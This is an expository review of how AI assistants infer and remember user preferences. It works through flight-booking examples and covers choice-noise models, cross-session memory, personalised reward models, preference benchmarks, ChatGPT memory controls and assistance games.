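Hess and Train mainly criticize a family of statistical models that give each person a scale parameter and are claimed to separate noise from taste. They show that the fitted parameter absorbs any tendency of weights to rise and fall together. For example, people who respond strongly to rebates on appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, and a scale parameter will make this look like reliability. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a survey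 in eight European countries, used one of these models and mentions that researchers often interpret the parameter as consistency of choice, which is unsafe if Hess and Train are right.

### Estimating reliability

An assistant can separate β from w if it knows w from another source. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, gave people a goal. Because the researchers knew what each person was trying to achieve, they could estimate β from that person's errors. An assistant could similarly ask the traveller to book a few trips for a colleague whose needs it already knows. This method assumes that she pursues an assigned goal as carefully as her own, and the researchers acknowledge that calibrating β this way may be difficult in some settings.

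They estimated β separately for three kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations (the person performs the task herself) and stopping a robot partway. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, had already shown how to treat such kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices. They also showed that each value of β corresponds to one average shortfall from the best available choice. At β = 0.05 per dollar, someone choosing between two flights that differ by $20 in value loses $5.40 on average.

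In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations on small grid maps, 20 calibration answers per feedback type were enough to fit β. When the simulated person was unreliable, an assistant with a fitted β learned the goal much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Setting β too high did far more damage than setting it too low. Suppose the traveller accidentally rejects a flight that is $60 better. At β = 0.05, that slip has a probability of 4.7% under the true weights, so the assistant still considers them plausible. At β = 0.2, the probability is about 6 in a million, and the assistant almost rules those weights out. The researchers therefore recommend choosing a β that is too low over one that is too high.

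A wrong β can also lead the assistant to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. The assistant learned more from demonstrations than from comparisons when the simulated person was reliable, and less when she was unreliable, even with the same β for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable person can do many uninformative things in a demonstration, while a comparison limits her to two options that the assistant picked because the answer would be useful. The researchers also tested seven people, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to estimate how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

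Most work on estimating each person's reliability comes from language model training, where many paid annotators compare pairs of answers. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a different β but assumes that the learner already knows it. Later methods estimate it. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) alternates between estimating the true preference behind conflicting labels and estimating how often each annotator reports it correctly. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of each of 227 annotators. Most were close to fully reliable, but a minority were much less reliable, even when the method started by assuming that nearly everyone was reliable.

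These methods identify unreliable people by their disagreement with a shared standard. This makes sense when there is one preference to recover, but a traveller's tastes are her own, and these methods would treat her as careless if she likes long layovers. Her consistency with herself is a better guide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring each annotator on whether their answers stay the same over time and across different wordings and option orders, and giving less weight to those who score badly.

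One β per person may still be too coarse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of question and much less reliable on others. The traveller may judge prices accurately but misjudge how tiring a connection will be.

### Fatigue

Answers could also become less reliable as the questions go on. If β drops from 1 to 0.5, an answer at d = 1 carries less than a third as much information. Evidence on this comes mainly from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between described options. A much-cited 1994 study by Bradley and Daly found that choices became significantly noisier over up to 16 questions. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) tested several data sets and found no clear decline in reliability in any of them. They had randomised the order of the questions so that hard questions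 at the end could not be mistaken for fatigue.

Other results are mixed. Several of the studies that Hess and colleagues review found that people became more consistent over the first six to ten questions and less consistent afterwards. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, errors increased towards the end. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, cites some evidence that errors and dropout rise as the number of questions approaches or exceeds 20. It adds that the first answers can be noisy too, so a few practice questions may help. Most of these surveys have far fewer questions than the 57 to 127 comparisons needed above, which is a reason to spread the questions over several sessions.

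Fatigue alone shrinks all the weights in the same proportion, so a change in their ratios must have another cause. Hess and colleagues found such changes and suggest that people may be discovering their preferences as they answer. In *Balancing the rota*, a study of nurses' preferences for shifts, aversion to losing whole weekends grew over 12 questions, while preferences about pay and night work stayed comparatively stable. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses had developed clearer preferences, grown tired or begun to answer strategically.

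### Remedies and their limit

The simplest remedy for random error is to ask the same question again. If the traveller picks the better flight 73% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 82% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 93% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because people remember what they said and repeat it.

When an error is systematic, asking more times makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a discount label added $30 to the appeal of the slower flight, although the faster flight was worth $25 more to the traveller. At β = 0.05, she chooses the slower flight 56% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers favours it about 90% of the time.

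A robust likelihood limits how much any one answer can count. The assistant might assume that one answer in ten is a random click, which replaces an answer's probability p with 0.9p + 0.05. Suppose she rejects a flight that is $200 better under one hypothesis and $200 worse under another. The ordinary Boltzmann model shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000, and the robust version by a factor of 19. This protects the estimate from a few stray answers, but not from a bias towards discount labels, which affects her answers consistently. The occasional booking in which she ignores the label may be the one that looks like a mistake.

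Pooling supplements her few answers with other people's. If other customers' weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 around a known average, that knowledge is as informative as about 20 of her own answers at d = 1. *PEBS* (2026) notes that treating everyone as the same person may produce a result that describes nobody, and instead uses partial pooling, which adjusts for each rater separately but pulls the adjustments towards the group.

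Full pooling can also get the average wrong. Suppose one traveller in three prefers flight A by 4 units, and the other two prefer flight B by 1.5 units each. At β = 1, travellers choose A only 45% of the time, so a single fitted utility favours B, although A is better on average by a third of a unit. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) found that estimates based only on pooled choices kept an error that more data could not remove. Partial pooling avoids much of this error for an individual, because her own answers gradually outweigh the group's. But if most customers fall for discount labels, the group average already contains the bias.

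Lowering β does not remove a bias. If people choose the biased answer three times out of four, maximum likelihood estimates its utility as ln 3 / β higher than the alternative's. That difference is 1.1 units at β = 1 and 11 units at β = 0.1, both in the wrong direction. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β reduced the damage from short-sightedness but not from over-optimism, and the assistant often still did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

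Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter language model in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They built training comparisons in which an answer showing a cognitive bias beat the correct one three times out of four. After training with any fixed β, or with random values, the model chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. They then had a second language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones, which raised accuracy to 67.6%. The improvement exceeded 80 percentage points for every bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but was at most 1 point for the four that it could barely detect. The method therefore depended on the judge's knowledge of what a biased answer looks like, which the choices themselves did not supply.

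## What is kept from one session to the next

When a session ends, the assistant has a posterior over what the person wants. The simplest way to carry it over is to use it as the prior for the next session. In the flight example, the first session ended with a probability of 0.88 that an hour is worth $40 to the traveller rather than $10. A week later she took the slower $200 flight, which lowered that probability to 0.74. An assistant with no memory of the first session would have started again at 0.5, dropped to 0.28, and concluded that an hour is probably worth $10 to her.

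Carrying over the whole posterior from one session to the next is correct if the person wants the same things in both. Often she does not, even when nothing about her has changed. Someone who books a family holiday one week and a rushed business trip the next will value time very differently in the two sessions. If the assistant carries over the whole posterior after the business trip, it will plan her next holiday as if she were in a hurry.

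### Separating the person from the trip

A two-level model avoids this mistake. Lasting preferences generate what the person wants in a session, which in turn generates the choices. Let μ be the value of an hour to the traveller on a typical trip, and θ its value on the current trip. Then

P(μ, θ, choices) = P(μ) × P(θ | μ) × P(choices | θ).

After each choice, the assistant uses Bayes' rule to update its joint belief about μ and θ. It acts on its belief about θ during the session. When the session ends, it keeps only its belief about μ, because the next session will have its own θ.

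Suppose the assistant's belief about μ is a normal distribution with a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $8. Her value for an hour also varies from trip to trip, with a standard deviation of $25. She then books a rushed business trip, and her choices in that session, taken alone, point to $100 an hour with a standard error of $10. The three variances are V = 64 for the uncertainty about μ, T = 625 for the variation between trips and S = 100 for the error in the session's evidence. With normal distributions, each estimate moves a fixed fraction of the way from $40 to $100:

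fraction for this trip = (V + T) / (V + T + S) = 689 / 789 = 0.87

fraction for the lasting value = V / (V + T + S) = 64 / 789 = 0.08

| Estimate | Before the session | After, with two levels | After, with one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour on this trip | $40 | $92 | $63 |
| Lasting value of an hour | $40 | $45 | $63 |

The one-level assistant, which sets T to zero, undervalues her time on the business trip and will overvalue it on the next holiday.

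More choices in the same session barely improve the estimate of her lasting value. Even if she made so many bookings for this trip that S fell to zero, the lasting estimate would rise only to $46, because all of them would concern one unusual trip. An assistant that started with no knowledge of her would need 29 sessions like this one to estimate μ with a standard error of $5. Collecting four times as many choices in every session would reduce that only to 26 sessions. The assistant therefore learns more about lasting preferences from a hundred choices spread over ten sessions than from a hundred in one session.

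A remark can explain unusual choices in a way that extra bookings cannot. If she mentions a noon meeting, and the assistant has already learned that meetings add about $50 to what she will pay for an hour, it predicts a value of $90. Choices that point to $100 are then only slightly above the prediction, so the lasting estimate rises by less than a dollar. Without such an explanation, the lasting estimate rises gradually over a run of similar sessions, and five rushed trips in a row would bring it to $58.

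### What each form of memory loses

The assistant can store what it has learned as a full distribution, a single best estimate, a written summary or a change to the language model's weights. A full distribution preserves the uncertainty that a single estimate loses, as in the earlier example with two hypotheses. If an estimate of $40 an hour rests on eleven earlier sessions, the business trip should raise it to $45, but if it rests on two, the trip should raise it to $60. For one preference weight, the assistant can preserve the uncertainty by storing a standard deviation with the estimate. For several, it also needs to store how their errors are related, since the bookings may have determined the ratio of two weights without determining either one.

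In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) store each user of a language model as a normal distribution. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into an estimate with its own variance, and the method averages these estimates, weighting each by one divided by its variance. In one of their examples, two people have consistent tastes, but the one who has made three comparisons gets a much wider distribution than the one who has made 19. A weakness of the formula is that every new comparison narrows the distribution, even one that contradicts the others, so extra uncertainty about an inconsistent person can come only from the variances that the network assigns to single comparisons.

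Storing uncertainty generally brought predicted probabilities closer to actual frequencies. On PRISM, a dataset of real people's feedback on conversations with language models, the average gap between the two was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a model that treats everyone alike. In one of four settings, the gap was slightly larger with stored uncertainty.

Even a full distribution omits the evidence behind it. Suppose the assistant discovers after ten sessions that discount labels sway the traveller. To correct its estimate, it needs to know which flights had labels and which ones she turned down, but a distribution over the value of an hour doesn't include this information. If the assistant has kept a record of her choices and the flights she was shown, it can redo the calculation with a better choice model. This record is small. Two hundred bookings, with ten flights listed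 for each and five facts about each flight, come to 10,000 values. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because the record shows where she has flown.

A written summary, such as "prefers fast flights for work", is easy to read and can include when a preference applies. But it leaves out how much the traveller would pay, how many bookings support the claim and how likely it is to be wrong. If the prompt contains both the summary of a session and the session itself, the model may also count the same evidence twice. With the same two hypotheses, counting one cheap choice twice would raise the probability that the traveller cares about price from 0.881 to 0.982.

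Retraining stores preferences in the model's weights, where they take up no space in the prompt. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) makes this practical for people who have given little feedback. It learns a starting point from many users, then uses a few of a new user's choices to adjust a small set of personal parameters. Gârbacea argues that training can change a model's underlying reasoning, while prompts mostly guide its surface behaviour, and that a long history does not fit in a prompt without losses. Gârbacea therefore favours using prompts for the immediate context and training for stable preferences. That division matches the two levels above, but it makes the most durable conclusions the hardest to check, because the user cannot read them in the weights. The developer also can't cleanly undo the effect of one mistaken booking without retraining on a record that leaves it out.

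### Starting from other people's data

In the first session the assistant has no posterior from earlier sessions, but it can get a prior from other customers' bookings. It can also use those bookings to estimate how much the value a person places on an hour varies from trip to trip, which it could not do from a single session with one customer.

*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) combines a prior of this kind with a very simple update. Its method, BLR-HAC, is for a robot that helps put things away, for example in a dishwasher. The person picks an object, the robot places it, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. Before the robot works with anyone, a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) is trained on the behaviour of 1,000 simulated people. It learns to turn a person's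 recent actions into a table with one weight for each pairing of an object and a location. The robot puts each object in the location with the highest weight.

From then on, only the table changes, through online logistic regression. If the robot puts a mug on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom shelf, the update subtracts a fixed amount from the weight for "mug, top" and adds it to the weight for "mug, bottom". With 25 objects and 25 locations, this takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for retraining the transformer, so the person does not have to wait.

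Before any online updates, the pretrained transformer chose the right location 77% of the time with five objects, 67% with ten and 41% with 25. A simple linear model with the same table of weights, trained on the same data, was right 67%, 52% and 29% of the time. Over 20 episodes, BLR-HAC did about as well as a transformer that kept retraining. When the researchers switched the simulated person's preferences halfway through, BLR-HAC lost the least accuracy at first, but the transformer recovered faster in the largest task.

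BLR-HAC stores a point estimate and updates it by a fixed step, so a correction counts as much after 20 episodes as after one. With a Bayesian update, each correction would change the estimate less as evidence accumulated. The tests were also easier than a real kitchen would be, because they used simulated people who corrected every mistake immediately.

Work on language models uses the same division between what people share and what is personal. A reward model is a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. *Reward factorisation* gives each user a personal mixture of shared scores:

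r(user, answer) = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + w₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

This is the weighted sum from the flight studies, except that the network learns the features φ from everyone's data. These features might correspond to brevity or formality. For a new user, the assistant has to estimate only the weights w. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) explains that three such methods, PAL, PReF and LoRe, fit these weights to the user's own comparisons and leave the shared features unchanged.

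How much personalisation helps depends heavily on who the users are. Lee and colleagues tested several methods on simulated users with very diverse tastes. A single reward model for everyone correctly predicted 90.4% of these users' comparisons, and the researchers' own method predicted 95.3%. For the real people in PRISM, the figures were 60.1% and 61.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Personalisation can even make predictions worse. PReF reached 94.4% on the simulated users it had trained on but only 81.1% on new ones, for whom the shared model scored 90.5%.

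Part of the small gain on PRISM may come from the new method being a better model of people in general, rather than from personal information. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes checking this by predicting a user's choices once with weights fitted to that user and once with weights fitted to a randomly chosen other user, and counting only the difference as a gain from personalisation.

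The question is hard to settle with the available data. After filtering, *One Adapts to Any* had data from 1,287 PRISM users, with about six conversations each. In its other dataset, 40 people each chose between summaries of Reddit posts about 3,750 times. After a few sessions, an assistant has more evidence about a person than the first dataset does, and far less than the second.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes a new user as a set of probabilities over earlier users. After each answer, the method uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the earlier users who would have answered the same way, and it predicts the new user's next choice from the choices of those earlier users. This is quick because the candidates are few and realistic. But a new user unlike any earlier one will still be described as a blend of the people who resemble them most,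 however many answers they give.

Synthetic users can help when real ones are too few. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) generated more than a million choices by invented people and trained a small language model to infer a new person's tastes from a handful of labelled choices. They note that N choices between two options can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of user, so eight choices can distinguish at most 256. An invented person whose description omitted diet, for example, could prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in another, so the researchers added details until the choices were consistent.

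In a study, 50 real people preferred the personalised answers to those of the original model 68% of the time. The questions were everyday ones, and the researchers avoided political and moral topics. Making the synthetic users consistent helps a model learn, but it also removes some of the contradictions an assistant will meet in real customers.

### Notes that an assistant writes for itself

*MultiSessionCollab* tests whether written notes improve later sessions. Each of 100 simulated users has three preferences about the assistant's behavior, such as answers of at most three sentences or an outline before each explanation. The user brings a new problem in mathematics, logic, general knowledge or medicine to each of 20 sessions. Only the user can see the problem, so the assistant has to ask about it. When an answer violates a preference, the user objects and refuses to proceed until the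 assistant complies.

In a reflection step after each session, the assistant rereads the conversation, identifies what the user asked it to change, and revises its notes on what the user prefers, when each preference applies and how to satisfy it. The next session begins with these notes in the prompt, and before each reply a language model picks out the parts relevant to the conversation. The assistant's instructions are to write down preferences it is sure about. This guards against invented preferences, but it also means the assistant doesn't record a suspicion from one session that it could have confirmed in a later one.

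The table gives Llama 3.3 70B's averages over the five sets of problems. Mem0 is an existing memory system that stores facts from the conversation after each exchange.

| Memory | Problems solved | Corrections per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Notes from reflection | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| The user's true preferences | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |

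The assistant did about as well with its notes as when it was told the preferences outright, although users had to correct it more often when it relied on notes. Most of the improvement in corrections and length came within the first five sessions. The rise in problems solved is partly due to the study's design, because a real person can often learn something from an answer in the wrong format. The same model solved 62% of the problems for simulated users with no preferences, so knowing users' preferences did not make up for most of the drop in problems solved that came from having to follow them.

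After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 21,700 for the conversations. On the medical problems, the researchers also tried giving the model, Llama 3.3, every past conversation. It solved 44% with the full history and 50% with the notes. With the full history, it often lost track of the conversation and wrote meaningless replies. Current models handle long prompts better, so this result is weak evidence about whether they still need notes.

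Bad notes can be worse than none. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 36.2% of problems without memory and 35.2% with it. Training the model with rewards for notes that included everything the user had objected to, and nothing made up, raised its success rate with memory to 39.6%.

The human study had 19 participants from one university, all with backgrounds in computer science or electrical engineering. Each worked through series of three sessions, with and without memory. By the third coding session, conversations averaged 6.3 turns with memory and 10.1 without. Satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.9 with memory and 2.6 without. Most of that difference came from growing frustration without memory, as satisfaction fell by more than a point over the three sessions, while with memory it rose by about half a point. Participants noticed that the notes helped less when the type of task changed, and that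 restating a preference worked better than relying on the assistant to remember it. They were mostly enforcing preferences the researchers had assigned them, so the study tests how well the assistant remembers stated rules more than how well it discovers unstated tastes.

### Finding the past sessions that apply

A preference from one setting can be wrong in another, as with the traveller's business trips and holidays. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which earlier sessions matter. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing a paper with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier sessions and a new request. The request mentions the setting but not the preference, so the model has to infer it from the user's feedback in earlier sessions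 with the same setting.

The researchers scored ten models on precision (how much of what the model inferred was right) and recall (how much of the true preference it found). The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49% precision and 65% recall. When the researchers removed all irrelevant sessions, its scores rose to 70% and 85%. Most models improved by a similar amount, so much of the difficulty lay in identifying the relevant sessions. In a sample of the worst answers from DeepSeek-R1, 86% applied a preference from the wrong setting. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the request alone.

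The models also gave more weight to recent sessions. In a third of the histories, the user had reversed a preference. The researchers expected these histories to be the hardest, but most models did best on them, because the sessions after the reversal tended to be near the end. Favouring recent sessions gives the right answer when a preference has changed, but the wrong one when the last few sessions happened to be business trips and the new request is for a holiday.

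Summaries of each session raised the score of the weakest model, Mistral 7B, by 13 points but slightly lowered the scores of the reasoning models. Most of the gain was in recall. The summaries made preferences easier to extract from every session, including irrelevant ones, but did little to help the models identify which preferences applied.

The models could act on a preference once they knew it. DeepSeek-R1's answers scored 9.7 out of 10 when it was told the true preference, and 7.7 when it had to infer it. All ten models are now old, so the scores are out of date. A language model wrote the test sessions so that a single named factor, such as a colleague or a place, determined each preference. Real histories are harder in that this factor may go unmentioned, as when a traveller doesn't say who is paying.

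### Learning from ordinary conversations

Few users fill in comparison forms, but many complain when an answer isn't what they wanted. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. They found that 27% of user messages refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, while only 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages refined a request or gave feedback.

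Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), turns these messages into training data in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites an answer to address the user's objection, then trains to prefer the rewrite to the original. The second is for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them against a short written description of the user's tastes, and the model trains on the best and the worst.

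The description, which the researchers call a persona, is drawn from the user's past conversations and is the only thing the system stores about an individual. All users share the retrained weights. In training, the model learns how to use a persona. Before training, adding personas to the prompt hardly helped Llama 3.1 8B. Another model judged its answers better suited to the user than ChatGPT's original answers 38% of the time without a persona and 40% with one. After training on rewrites, the figures were 55% without a persona and 63% with one. The persona also made the trained model slightly worse at following instructions. In a small study, ten human judges preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's nearly three times out of four.

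The method worked only after heavy filtering. The model gained 2.5 points in the overall evaluation when trained on all the rewrites, and 23.4 points when a reward model first removed the poor ones. Much real feedback is careless, contradictory or harmful, but the researchers also count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise. Removing it may exclude users with unusual tastes. Scoring rewrites against the persona reduces this risk only if the persona already includes those tastes.

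### What users can see and correct

OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two ChatGPT memory settings that users can turn on or off. One lets ChatGPT use saved memories, which are details the user has asked it to remember, such as a dietary preference. The other lets it draw on past chats, so an old remark about liking Thai food can influence a lunch suggestion. ChatGPT does not retain every detail from those chats, and OpenAI advises users to save anything ChatGPT should always take into account.

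At first, ChatGPT's memory consisted only of saved memories. ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an explicit request. OpenAI acknowledges that they tend to go out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process it calls "dreaming", which goes through the chat history and selects what to remember, much like the reflection step in *MultiSessionCollab*. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI found that adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026 with a newer version.

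ChatGPT users can view their saved memories and a memory summary, and delete what they don't want. To remove a piece of information completely, users are told to delete it from the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, explains that memories are not tied to particular conversations, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. A user who finds a wrong memory can delete it but may not be able to tell which conversation led to it.

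Deletion is also a crude way to correct the most likely kind of error. Suppose the traveller finds the note "always takes the fastest flight, whatever the price", which the assistant wrote after her business trip. Deleting it would lose something true about how she travels for work. Adding "when my employer is paying" would keep that information and stop the assistant from applying it to her holidays.

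## Acting on an uncertain estimate during a session

Even with good notes from earlier sessions, an assistant often has to act before it knows what the traveller wants on this trip. It can act on its current belief, ask her a question first, or do something useful that also reveals what she wants. Asking can prevent a wrong guess, but each question takes up her time, and many answers would not change what the assistant does next.

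### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant has narrowed the list to two flights. Booking the right one is worth 10 to the traveller, the wrong one is worth 0, and each question she answers subtracts 1. Her answers are right 88.1% of the time, as in the earlier example with β = 2. The assistant assigns probability 0.6 to flight A being the right one.

If the assistant books A straight away, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks first and she answers "A", Bayes' rule raises the probability of A to 0.917. If she answers "B", the probability of A falls to 0.168 and the assistant books B instead. Either way it books the flight she names, which is right 88.1% of the time, so the expected value of asking first is 0.881 × 10 − 1 = 7.81.

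If the assistant gives A a probability of 0.95, the answer "B" would lower it only to 0.72, and the assistant would still book A. Asking then gives 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, while booking at once gives 9.5.

The value of information is the expected gain from better decisions after an answer, before the cost of asking is subtracted:

value of information = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now).

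Here the value of an answer is 2.81 at a belief of 0.6 and zero at 0.95. It reaches zero at 0.881, because beyond that point a single answer can't outweigh the belief. The assistant should stop asking earlier, at 0.781, where the value drops below the cost of 1. Asking also helps only if the answer is reliable enough. If β were 0.5, her answers would be right only 62.2% of the time, and asking at a belief of 0.6 would give 5.22, which is worse than booking at once.

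This calculation covers only the next question, so it can undervalue a series of questions. Suppose each question subtracts only 0.1 from the expected value, and her first answer has raised the belief in A to 0.917. A second answer can't change the booking, so it has no value on its own. But if it contradicts the first, the belief falls back to 0.6, and a third answer becomes worth having. An assistant that plans for this possibility has an expected value of 9.57, compared with 9.17 if it books now.

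Some actions advance the task and also gather information. Suppose the assistant can hold flight A for a day and show it to her. She never objects to the right flight, she notices a wrong one 88.1% of the time, and switching costs her 3.

| Belief in A | Book A | Ask, then book | Hold A and show her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.00 | 7.81 | 8.47 |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | 7.81 | 9.23 |
| 0.95 | 9.50 | 8.50 | 9.81 |

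Holding the flight is best at all three beliefs because the penalty for switching after a mistake is small. If that penalty were 5, holding would be worth 7.76 at a belief of 0.6, and asking would be slightly better.

### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts acting, asking and learning into a single model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The model has two players, a human and a robot, and specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, how those actions change the world, and the possible preference parameters θ. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human learns its actual value. At each step, both see the state, choose an action and observe what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

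The robot gets no separate reward for learning or for asking. A question is an action like any other, and it is worthwhile only if the answer leads to enough extra reward later to make up for any reward lost by asking. The shared reward also keeps the robot from adopting the human's tastes as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without starting to want coffee itself.

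The researchers proved that the robot can play optimally if it knows only the current state of the world and its own belief about θ, without the history that produced that belief. But the proof assumes that the model of the human is correct, so there is still reason to keep a record of past choices in case the model is wrong.

In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human chooses to make two staples, two paperclips or one of each while the robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

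Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that assumes the human is ignoring it learns only that θ is below 0.5. It acts on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When both play optimally, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

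A traveller who knows that her assistant is learning her preferences may turn down an acceptable flight with a stopover to show that she dislikes stopovers. An assistant that treats this as an ordinary choice will overestimate how bad the flight was for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions per condition. Robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that just collected the most reward. They learned best when they assumed the human was moderately reliable. A robot that assumed the human acted randomly learned nothing, and one that assumed the human was near-perfect could not tell apart the many reward functions that lead to the same best path.

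Computing the best strategies is hard. The researchers reduced the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single planner in which θ is a hidden part of the world. At each step, the planner has to choose what the human would do under every possible θ. With the 624 possible users in the flight study of Qiu and colleagues and three flights to choose from, there are 3⁶²⁴ ways to assign a flight to each user, a number with 298 digits. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to cut the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games it made solvable, the simulated human acted to teach the robot, and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching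 and earned more reward.

An optimal pair of strategies also requires the two players to coordinate in advance, which real users and assistants can't do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which each side learns its own strategy. What the human wants can change every round, and the assistant sees only the human's action and the resulting reward. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

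Their algorithms divide the work in a way that may be useful in practice. The human changes strategy rarely, so that each action keeps its meaning, and the assistant adapts quickly when the human does change. But the guarantee is informative only for very long interactions. With three actions on each side and 100 rounds, the bound on the shortfall exceeds the total available reward, even if its unstated constant is only 1. The guarantee also requires that the assistant's actions don't affect the sequence of preferences. Real users don't run a prescribed learning algorithm, and they rarely give the assistant an exact reward after each round.

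### Learning while acting

In many systems, one module estimates what the person wants, and another then acts on that estimate. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single policy should both learn and act, as in an assistance game.

The first advantage is that the assistant can plan around answers it does not have yet. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. If the three are equally likely, a robot that guesses now will be wrong two times out of three, and one that waits for her answer before starting will serve the pie late. All three pies need the same crust, so the best plan is to make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home, and add the filling. A system that finishes learning before it acts can't follow this plan, because the question comes in the middle of the work.

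The second advantage is that the assistant asks only about what it may need to know. A module whose only task is to learn the reward function has reason to ask what colour Alice would paint her house, or where she would hide if aliens landed, because both answers are facts about her preferences. An assistant that also plans its own actions can predict that these situations are unlikely to come up, so it can leave the questions until they do.

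The third is that it can learn from what a person is doing and help with the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A system that finishes learning before it helps would watch her bake a whole pie and help with the next.

Alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, does not produce these advantages. The learning module still has no information about what the acting module will do, and the acting module can't plan for answers that will arrive later.

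Separate learning is good enough when all the feedback arrives before the assistant acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot should act on the average θ under its belief if it will receive no more feedback. The average is not enough when more feedback is coming, because it does not show what the assistant is unsure about. For example, an assistant might be certain that an hour is worth $40 to the traveller, or it might think $10 and $70 equally likely. The average is $40 in both cases, but only in the second might the assistant need to ask.

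Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues point out in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, discourages them from hedging or asking clarifying questions because it rewards single answers that people rate highly. They add that coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot cannot ask what the programmer meant before completing an ambiguous line.

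The main objection to the single policy is the amount of computation it requires. An ideal assistant would keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have, update all of them whenever she did something, and plan for every answer she might give. Shah acknowledges that this is intractable and describes the paper as an analysis of what an ideal assistant would do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the algorithms of Malik and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues perform well in experiments, but neither comes with a proof of optimal play.

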